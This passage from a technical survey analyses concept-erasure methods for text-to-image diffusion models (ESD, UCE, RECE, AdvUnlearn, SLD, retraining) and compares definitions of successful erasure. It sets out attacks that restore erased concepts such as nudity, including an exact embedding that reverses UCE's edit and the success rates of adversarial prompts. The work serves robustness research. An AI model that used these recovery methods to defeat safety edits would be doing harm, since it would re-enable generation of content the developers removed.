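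*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports how six models with Van Gogh's style erased responded to 100 training steps on pictures in that style. At the end, AdvUnlearn's model still kept the style out of 72.5% of its images. For CeFlune, the paper's own method, that share fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to zero after 100. The other four methods, including ESD and UCE, ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. The paper presents quick recovery as a possible advantage if the reason for the erasure no longer applies, but it is a failure under a definition based on the effort needed to bring the concept back.

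ESD and UCE were both tested in enough of these experiments to show how much their ranking depends on the effort allowed. The first row below gives the estimated barrier, and the other rows give how often the concept returned. The concepts and versions of ESD differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Permitted effort | ESD | UCE | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes on the sampler | 75.5 nats | 3.9 nats | ESD |
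| Search over embeddings | 31.8% | 71.2% | ESD |
| Extra noise during sampling | 27.7% | 21.9% | UCE |
| Training on other celebrities | 95.0% | 0.4% | UCE |
| Training on example pictures | 47.0% | 58.3% | ESD |
| Training with ESD's objective reversed | 76.7% | 48.8% | UCE |

Each method does better in three comparisons. It makes little sense to say that one removes a concept more thoroughly unless we specify the kind of effort used to bring the concept back.

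### What the same effort does to a never-trained model

Training on a concept can also teach it to a model that never had it. Ren and colleagues taught their photograph-trained model each painter's style by training an add-on on an average of 22 paintings. They trained the same kind of add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data contained an estimated 191 million images with art. Participants judged the two models about equally good at restyling existing pictures, so extensive earlier training on art made little difference with this amount of added training.

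Even a model never trained on the concept therefore fails the definition if the budget $B$ is large enough. With no limit on the budget, someone could overwrite every weight, so no model that users can train meets the definition for every $B$.

Smaller efforts can separate the models better because they have to rely on what a model already contains, whereas a long training run can supply everything itself. Ren and colleagues also tried StyleAligned, which transfers a style through the model's attention layers without training. Its score for style similarity was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but 0.22 on the model trained on photographs.

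This suggests a repair. Instead of a fixed budget, the definition can require that the concept cost about as much to bring back as it would cost to teach:

$$E_p(M_u)\ \ge\ (1-\tau)\,E_p(M_n),$$

where $M_u$ is the erased model, $M_n$ the never-trained model and $\tau$ a tolerance. Both models must face the same procedures, example pictures and detector. If 5 paintings restore Van Gogh's style in the erased model and the never-trained model needs 22, the erased model has kept a large head start. If both need 22, the recovery is no evidence of retained knowledge.

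Few studies have run this comparison. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) did so for image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. The researchers trained the models further on only the remaining data. Accuracy on the unlearned examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed at 50% in a model retrained from scratch without them. The gap is convincing because the further training included none of the unlearned examples. The distance between the original and unlearned weights also helped to predict resistance to relearning, which agrees with Zhu's result for leak rates.

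Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran the control on image generators. A model that had unlearned a handwritten digit took longer to relearn it than a retrained model took to learn it. On celebrity faces, where the erased concepts were features such as eyeglasses, the unlearned model was faster than the retrained one. The same approach therefore met the relative definition on digits but not on faces. They did not run the comparison on ImageNet, their most varied dataset, because it required too much computation. Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is a similar control for embedding search, which leaves the weights unchanged.

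None of the fine-tuning experiments on Stable Diffusion described above reports such a control. How much this matters depends on the concept and the training pictures. The celebrity results hardly need one, because faces are specific. Van Gogh's style is a harder case, because the related concepts in *The Illusion of Unlearning* included Impressionism, Fauvism and "vivid and expressive landscape". A model that had never seen a Van Gogh might learn something close to his style from those pictures. When the training pictures show the concept itself, as in *Erased or Dormant?*, a quick recovery without the control is very weak evidence that the model had retained the concept.

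### The filtered, never-trained and ruined models

No number of queries can bring the concept back in the filtered model, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the erasure with almost no effort. An effort definition can therefore distinguish this model from one that has lost the concept, if the definition permits removing the filter. Safe Latent Diffusion has the same weakness, since its protection consists only of instructions to the sampler. Zhu estimated an average barrier of 4.2 nats for it across 13 concepts, compared with 145.9 for UCE.

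A model never trained on the concept passes the relative version by definition, but it fails the absolute version once the budget is large enough to train an add-on with a few dozen paintings.

The ruined model scores far too well. If every pixel is random, any particular picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a barrier of about 4.4 million nats. If the developer has also randomised the weights, bringing back Van Gogh's style means teaching the model to draw from scratch, which takes more effort than teaching the style to a useful model. The relative version doesn't exclude this model either, so both versions need a separate requirement about what the model keeps. For this reason, Suriyakumar and colleagues consider only models that remained useful after erasure.

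A milder form of the problem occurs in practice. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of a language model after attempts to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Two versions with little general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so they would have scored better on a test of effort alone.

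### Why no experiment establishes the minimum

As with searches over prompts, attempts to bring the concept back can prove that a model fails the definition but not that it passes. Even if 500 images don't bring back golf balls, 50 better-chosen ones might.

The relative version has this difficulty for both models. Suppose the best known procedure needs 20 paintings for the erased model and 22 for the never-trained one. A better procedure might need 3 for the erased model and still 22 for the never-trained one, or it might need 3 for both. The measured ratio can therefore be higher or lower than the true ratio.

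A workable version has to replace the minimum over every possible procedure with a short list, such as one embedding search and two kinds of fine-tuning. If the example pictures, step sizes, detector and random seeds are fixed for each procedure, researchers can measure the effort directly for an erased model and a retrained one. The result covers only the procedures on the list. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for a text-to-image model the size of Stable Diffusion.

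## Which erasure methods could meet which definition

A method can leak because its training fell short of its objective or because the objective itself allows leaks. Experiments on finished models rarely distinguish these causes. We therefore assume that every method fully achieves its training objective, and work out from the objective's formula which definitions the resulting model would meet.

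### Objectives that cover only listed prompts

Most methods that train the denoiser share one template. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write it as an erasing loss plus a retention loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y_c))-\epsilon_{\text{tar}}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y_r))-\epsilon_0(z_t,t,e(y_r))\big\|^2 .$$

The prompt $y_c$ names the concept, and the prompts $y_r$ come from a list of things to keep. The methods differ mainly in the target $\epsilon_{\text{tar}}$, the noise the model should predict instead of its original prediction.

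If both terms are zero, the denoiser does what the developer wanted for every listed prompt, but this guarantees nothing about other prompts. For example, a denoiser could return the target when the embedding is exactly that of "a painting by Van Gogh", and the original prediction otherwise. Its loss would be zero, yet for "a painting by Vincent" it would produce as many Van Goghs as the original model. Real networks can't switch so sharply, so training on one prompt also changes the response to similar ones, but the objective doesn't determine how far that change spreads.

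Li and colleagues measured how far erasing "nudity" with ESD spread to related words. The predicted noise changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) found in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the spread also depends on which weights the method trains. When they trained only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the concept's name brought the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers with the same objective made the model robust to such mistakes.

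An objective of this kind can therefore imply a leak limit only for the prompts on its list, not for all texts, let alone all embeddings.

### Negative guidance

ESD comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. With the latent and the step left out of the notation, its target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{tar}}=\epsilon_0(\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(y_c)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing)\big],$$

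which is the classifier-free guidance formula with a negative scale, $-\eta$, so it pushes the picture away from the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues derive it from a distribution that lowers the probability of an image according to how strongly the image suggests the prompt:

$$p_u(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y_c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

In the earlier example, a prompt produces a Van Gogh 80% of the time, another painting 15% and a photograph 5%. If an empty prompt produces them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time, the formula with $\eta=1$ turns the Van Gogh prompt into one that gives about 98% photographs, 1.8% other paintings and 0.001% Van Goghs. The minimum-change solution would have given 75% other paintings and 25% photographs. ESD's target nearly eliminates other painters' work too, because any painting is better evidence than a photograph that the prompt named a painter. This fits the observation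 by Cho and colleagues that ESD's pictures have hardly any style, whereas retrained models paint in a consistent wrong one, a difference that perfect training would not remove.

Even with zero loss, the model wouldn't follow the formula exactly. Combining noise predictions in this way doesn't correspond to a true diffusion process, just as ordinary guidance doesn't. Users also add guidance of their own. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, sampling at scale $s$ gives

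$$\epsilon_0(\varnothing)-s\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(y_c)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing)\big],$$

so at the common setting of 7.5 the push is 7.5 times as strong as the one in the objective. A low leak rate for the listed prompt is likely, but the objective sets no number.

The formula also penalises images that suggest the word, and these are not the same as the images in $C$. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male body part in 60 images generated from the prompt "nudity". Pictures of naked men are thus weak evidence for the word, so the formula hardly lowers their probability. On the I2P prompts, ESD reduced the number of female body parts from 204 to 15, but male ones only from 56 to 13. UCE showed the same imbalance, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the model's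 biased interpretation of "nudity".

The two versions of ESD share an objective but affect other prompts very differently. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly spares other artists, while training the other layers (ESD-u) removes parts of his style from many artists' pictures. *CRCE* (2025) criticises the objective for naming only the target and ignoring related concepts, so the effect on those concepts depends on which layers are trained.

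Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users can't circumvent their method even with access to the weights. Nothing in the objective supports this claim, and Pham and colleagues refuted it within months with an embedding search. Gandikota and colleagues did not claim to match a retrained model, and they distinguished erasing a visual concept from simulating the removal of known training examples.

### Mapping the concept to a substitute

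Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, uses an anchor prompt $a$, such as "a painting" for Van Gogh. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x_{0\ldots T}\mid a)\,\big\|\,p_u(x_{0\ldots T}\mid y_c)\big),$$

where $x_{0\ldots T}$ is the whole series of latents from noise to picture. At zero, the unwanted prompt gives exactly the anchor's images, so the method meets a leak limit on its listed prompts if the anchor does.

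That condition can fail. To remove pictures that the model had memorised, Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for anchor prompts describing similar content. In many cases these prompts still produced the memorised picture, so the researchers had to filter out those images before training.

The loss they use in practice is also weaker than the KL divergence. To save memory, it compares the model under training with itself:

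$$\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_u(a)]-\epsilon_u(y_c)\big\| ,$$

where sg means that the gradient ignores the first prediction. This loss is zero whenever the two prompts get the same response, even if both produce Van Goghs or both produce noise. Only a second term, the ordinary training loss on the original model's anchor images, excludes those outcomes.

Another variant trains directly on about 1,000 generated anchor images, with captions rewritten to name the unwanted concept. A model trained perfectly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images. The variant is useful because training stops long before that point.

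Mapping a concept to an anchor chosen by hand probably doesn't reproduce what a retrained model would generate. If one developer maps "Van Gogh" to "a painting" and another maps it to "a photograph", and both reach zero loss, their models give different images for the same prompt. At most one can then match a model retrained without Van Gogh. Probably neither does, because the wrong styles that Cho and colleagues saw in retrained models came from the training data, not from anyone's choice of prompt. A developer could look for an anchor that imitates such a style, but would need the retrained model for comparison.

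The choice of substitute has large effects on everything else the model draws. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased objects with seven substitutes each and tested 25 kinds of object, with 500 images for each kind. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. An empty prompt or an unrelated object harmed concepts close to the erased one. A close relative gave the best preservation, for example when "Clumber spaniel" replaced "English springer". In similar tests on ten concepts, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELECT*, found that distant substitutes suppressed the concept more strongly than overlapping ones but caused the most damage, both to nearby concepts and overall.

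### Closed-form edits of the attention layers

UCE, by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It replaces each key or value matrix $W_0$ in the cross-attention layers with a new one. In the form that Gong and colleagues use, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2 ,$$

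where the $c_i$ are embedding vectors of unwanted concepts, the $c_i^*$ are their substitutes and the $c_j$ are concepts to keep. The last term penalises every change to the matrix and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out, guarantees that the solution exists. A formula gives the exact minimum in about a second, so perfect success at the objective is a fact here and not an assumption.

A two-dimensional example shows what this success is worth. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer passes every vector on unchanged. Let the concept be $(1,0)$ and its substitute $(0,1)$, and leave out the list of concepts to keep. The solution is

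$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}&0\\[2mm]\dfrac{1}{1+\lambda}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the concept's vector now gives $(0.09,\,0.91)$, close to the substitute. But the vector $(11,-10)$ gives exactly $(1,0)$, the concept's old value, so anyone who can insert that vector gets the old behaviour back. At $\lambda=0.5$, which *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses for UCE, the shorter vector $(3,-2)$ also gives $(1,0)$.

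As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the recovery vector grows without limit and the matrix approaches

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its output always has a zero in the first position, so no input gives $(1,0)$ and the direction is lost entirely. This also distorts other concepts. For example, a harmless concept at $(1,1)$, which shares a component with the unwanted one, now comes out as $(0,2)$.

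The direction disappears in this limit only because the concept and its substitute are at right angles. In general the recovery vector is

$$c+\frac{\|c\|^2}{\lambda+c\cdot c^*}\,(c-c^*).$$

If the overlap $c\cdot c^*$ is half of $\|c\|^2$, the vector $3c-2c^*$ still restores the old value when $\lambda$ is practically zero.

#### Many layers at once

Recovery ought to be harder in a real model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 32 key and value matrices. A vector of 768 numbers would have to reproduce the old output of all of them, which amounts to about 25,000 equations. When each matrix has changed in its own way, as after fine-tuning, no vector will normally satisfy them all. The best that an attacker can do is a compromise, and Gong and colleagues compute it by least squares:

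$$\min_v\;\sum_i\|W_i'v-W_ic\|^2 .$$

UCE itself is easier to undo than this suggests. Its solution multiplies every original matrix by the same matrix $M$, which depends only on the embeddings and the penalties:

$$W_i'=W_iM,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

If $M$ has an inverse, as it almost always does, the vector $M^{-1}c$ exactly restores the old keys and values in all 32 matrices. Because the prompt reaches the denoiser only through these matrices, multiplying every vector of a prompt's embedding by $M^{-1}$ produces the same picture as the original model with the same seed. Computing $M$ requires knowing only the edited and kept concepts and the penalties.

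UCE's worst-case leak rate over all embeddings therefore equals the original model's. The edit amounts to a filter on the input, as Pham and colleagues suspected. However, there may be no text that corresponds to $M^{-1}c$, so people who can only type prompts can't simply reverse the edit.

Recovery is only approximate if $M$ has no inverse or if the layers differ. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which edits only the layers most responsible for a concept. A vector that restores the edited layers generally gives the wrong output in the unedited ones.

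#### How RECE responds

RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, finds a vector that still produces the concept, erases that vector too, and repeats. In the two-dimensional example, erasing $(11,-10)$ moves the recovery vector to about $(-235,\,236)$, which increases its length from 15 to 332 but does not eliminate it. Each round multiplies the matrices by another invertible matrix $M$, and a product of invertible matrices is invertible, so the worst case over all embeddings does not change. RECE moves the vectors that still produce the concept further from those that ordinary text produces.

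Erasing such long vectors also badly damages unrelated pictures. RECE therefore penalizes length in its search, which can hide the leak. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 changes the search result from $(11,-10)$ to about $(0.50,\,-0.41)$, which restores only 4.5% of the old value. A developer might conclude that the concept is gone, although an attacker can search without the penalty.

When RECE was used to erase nudity, its vectors still produced naked bodies in the first three rounds, but not from the fourth onward. Gong and colleagues stopped there to avoid harming other images. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded against the finished model 13.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% against UCE. Two attacks that optimise prompts using the model's weights still succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% against UCE. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion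 Models* finds that RECE's extra robustness comes with worse general images.

#### Double projection

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a method from the 2026 CVPR conference, state their goal as a leak limit: for every target prompt, the probability of an unwanted image must be at most $\delta$. Their edit works on the attention matrices. It requires that the change have no effect at all on the kept vectors, and then moves the concept to its substitute:

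$$W'=W_0+\frac{W_0(c^*-c)(Pc)^\top}{\|Pc\|^2},$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions at right angles to every kept vector. If $(0,1)$ is on the list of things to keep in the two-dimensional example, this gives the matrix that UCE only approaches as $\lambda$ goes to zero. No input then yields $(1,0)$, and $(0,1)$ stays exactly as it was.

The same generally happens if the substitute is a combination of the kept vectors. An attacker may still match the old output in a single small layer, where many inputs share one output, but can't match it in all layers at once. If the substitute isn't such a combination, an exact recovery vector usually exists, as with UCE. Even when it is, each edit removes only one direction, and a description that doesn't name the concept may reach it through other directions.

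The exact guarantee therefore covers the kept concepts but not the leak rate. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the unwanted vector moves, but even a large move doesn't ensure that the concept disappears from the picture. The measured leak rates were nevertheless low. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images with double projection, compared with 7.8% for UCE and 7.2% for ESD. On the newer model FLUX, the rates were 1.0% for double projection and 23.9% for UCE.

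Accuracy on the other objects still fell by 2.4 percentage points, against 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. Zhang and colleagues explain that a word's vector in a real prompt also depends on its position and the words around it, so it differs from the vector on the list. The list is also limited in size, because 768 independent kept vectors would leave no direction to change. UCE reaches its limit earlier. It erased 100 artists with little loss, but at 500 the pictures no longer matched their prompts.

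### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent maximises the denoiser's error on noisy versions of the concept's pictures:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y_c))\big\|^2 .$$

This objective has no maximum, because the prediction error can always grow. Optimising it therefore damages the model without limit, and the model stays useful only if the developer stops training early. Kumari and colleagues tested a version that stops rewarding errors above 1 and penalises changes to the weights. A denoiser that always predicts zero noise has an average error of 1 per coordinate, so the capped objective is satisfied when the model can no longer denoise a Van Gogh at all. The capped version produced worse images of related concepts than their own method did.

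Gradient ascent disturbs the denoiser at the latents where a Van Gogh forms, unlike methods that change the model's response to a name. This may be why it resisted the embedding search of Lu and colleagues so well. But its formula doesn't cover Van Goghs that the model could reach by other routes or specify what the model should draw instead, so it doesn't guarantee a leak limit or a match with retraining.

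The task vector method has no objective for the erased model, only a formula for its weights. With $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights of the copy trained on the concept, it sets

$$\theta_u=\theta_0-\alpha(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0).$$

For a small $\alpha$, the prediction changes approximately in proportion:

$$\epsilon_u\approx\epsilon_0-\alpha(\epsilon_{\text{ft}}-\epsilon_0).$$

This closely resembles ESD's target, but it uses a copy trained on Van Goghs in place of the Van Gogh prompt and applies to every input, including an empty prompt. The approximation gets worse as $\alpha$ grows, and no value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a stated leak rate. Training the copy better doesn't help either. If the original model already drew Van Goghs perfectly, more training on them would change nothing, leaving nothing to subtract.

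### Training against attacks

AdvUnlearn, which *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces, alternates between attacking the model and repairing it:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,v^*)\quad\text{where}\quad v^*=\arg\min_{v\in V}\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,v).$$

The inner step searches for an input in $V$ that still produces the concept, and the outer step trains the model to treat that input as erased. STEREO also searches for such inputs before a final round of erasure.

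With ideal training, adversarial training could give a worst-case guarantee. If the search always found the input with the largest erasing loss in $V$, and training brought that loss to zero, every input in $V$ would receive the target response, and the leak rate anywhere in $V$ would be that of the target. $V$ couldn't contain all embeddings, because the model would then give the same response to every prompt. It has to be a region around the concept, and the guarantee covers only that region.

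AdvUnlearn doesn't meet these conditions even in theory, because its search minimises a different loss from the one that training reduces. The strongest attack under the search loss may not be the worst failure under the training loss. In practice the search is also short. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, explain that AdvUnlearn estimates its attack loss from one random noise sample per step, and that a similar method, R.A.C.E., uses the same sample throughout. On three partly erased models, they compared these two kinds of search with one that used ten samples per step. The ten-sample search found embeddings whose images resembled the concept more closely, with an average CLIP score of 26.2, against 25.0 and 23.8 for the other two.

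The thorough search is more practical for an attacker, who needs to succeed only once, than for the developer, who must repeat it throughout training. Each repair also changes the model, so an embedding that was harmless in one round may produce the concept in the next. As with Dark Miner, the developer learns only that one kind of search no longer finds the concept. That search may still miss embeddings that produce it, just as a search for short vectors misses $(11,-10)$ in the two-dimensional example.

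AdvUnlearn can train either the denoiser or the text encoder, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that training the text encoder gives the best robustness. That robustness applies only to users who are limited to entering prompts. Training the text encoder leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model themselves can restore the original model by loading the freely available CLIP encoder.

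Newer attacks confirm that robustness to one search doesn't carry over to another. Li and colleagues found that a prompt search succeeded against AdvUnlearn's model 64.8% of the time, not much below the 76.1% for plain ESD. AdvUnlearn's model produced nudity for 15.5% of the test prompts before any attack. In one test in *VisualErase* (2026), every listed attack on STEREO's model failed except *TINA+*, which succeeded 94% of the time.

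*TINA+* searches for seeds, and a seed can carry information about the picture, so part of that 94% may come from the search rather than the model. But the same attack never succeeded against the model that *VisualErase* trained to redirect the whole image generation process, and that model still generated other images well. Since the attack doesn't succeed against every useful model, its success against STEREO is more damaging. The *VisualErase* result doesn't show that the model would withstand future attacks.

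The region around a concept also contains neighbouring concepts, so forcing one response on the whole region changes those too. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands Pham and colleagues' embedding search but reduces image quality, while AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. remain vulnerable to the search. In tests by Lu and colleagues, STEREO also impaired the generation of unrelated objects more than UCE did. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) documents damage to other concepts as a general problem of erasure, and Li and colleagues say that earlier methods did not solve the trade-off between robustness and preservation.

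Adversarial search can also protect other concepts. Bui and colleagues use it to find the substitute for the erased concept that least damages the others. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of closed-form and trained methods, this approach lowered accuracy on other objects by only 5.6 percentage points, but it took 91 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for ESD and 7 seconds for double projection. It does not protect against attacks on the erased concept.

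### Steering the sampler

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and subtracts an unwanted direction at each sampling step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_0(\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_0(y)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_0(y_c)-\epsilon_0(\varnothing))\big].$$

The weight $\mu$ varies across the latent and from step to step. If the user's prompt $y$ is the unwanted prompt $y_c$ and $\mu=1$ everywhere, the two differences cancel and the user gets a picture for an empty prompt. For any other prompt, only the part of the push that resembles $y_c$ cancels.

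SLD's correction applies to every text and every embedding, which no list of training prompts can cover. But its strength isn't tied to a leak rate, and a prompt that pushes hard enough towards the concept overcomes it. In Gong and colleagues' tests on I2P, SLD left 354 of 646 exposed body parts. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that negative guidance itself limits removal, since several methods that use it failed to reduce nudity beyond a certain point. SLD involves no training, so it can't be improved by finding a better optimum.

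### Training towards a stated distribution

TILDE is the only trained method here that targets one of the definitions. At the ideal optimum, its images follow the minimum-change solution for prompts in its training population, with CLIP similarity in place of an ideal judge. Training does not constrain its images for other prompts, and its target differs from a retrained model by design.

The method as built may be unable to reach this optimum. The correction it needs at each step depends on the latent, the step and the prompt. George and colleagues compute part of this correction from the model's current estimate of the finished image, which depends on the prompt, and leave the rest to a small extra network. That network receives only the latent and the step, so it cannot learn how its part of the correction varies with the prompt.

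### Retraining

Retraining matches itself by construction, and bringing the concept back costs as much as teaching it. Neither fact limits the leak rate.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the largest practical test of retraining on filtered data. Its developers filtered out explicit images and trained a new model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In the ESD study, Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0. The filter may have missed many explicit images, or the model may have generalised from swimwear and classical art, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

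Gong and colleagues counted 485 individual body parts in images from the next version, 2.1, compared with 354 for SLD, 186 for UCE, 121 for ESD and 66 for RECE. All four methods therefore produced less nudity than the retrained model, although none of them produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded against version 2.1 in 72.5% of attempts, more often than against any erased model in the study. For a developer who only wants fewer nude images, retraining was the most expensive option and the least effective. The training data were imperfectly filtered, however, so retraining on cleaner data might do better.

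### Methods against definitions

The table applies each definition to each method. "By construction" means that the method guarantees the property, and "at the ideal optimum only" means that only perfect training would guarantee it. "Measured, not proved" means that at least one published test found a leak rate or bound of about 15% or less, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. "No" means that neither the objective nor the published tests discussed here give grounds for a pass. For Concept Ablation, the second column assumes an anchor that rarely shows the concept. The third column excludes seeds chosen by the user, and the last uses the relative version of the effort definition.

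| Method | Matches a retrained model | Low leak rate on prompts naming the concept | Low leak rate for every text and embedding | Certified low rate near a prompt | As costly to restore as to teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | no | measured, not proved | no | no | no |
| Concept Ablation | no | at the ideal optimum only | no | measured, not proved | no |
| UCE | no | measured, not proved | no | measured, not proved | no |
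| RECE | no | measured, not proved | no | no | no |
| Double projection | no | measured, not proved | no | no | no |
| Gradient ascent | no | measured, not proved | measured, not proved | no | no |
| Task vectors | no | measured, not proved | measured, not proved | no | no |
| STEREO | no | measured, not proved | measured, not proved | no | no |
| AdvUnlearn | no | measured, not proved | no | no | no |
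| SLD | no | no | no | no | no |
| TILDE | no | at the ideal optimum only | no | no | no |
| Retraining | by construction | measured, not proved | no | no | by construction |
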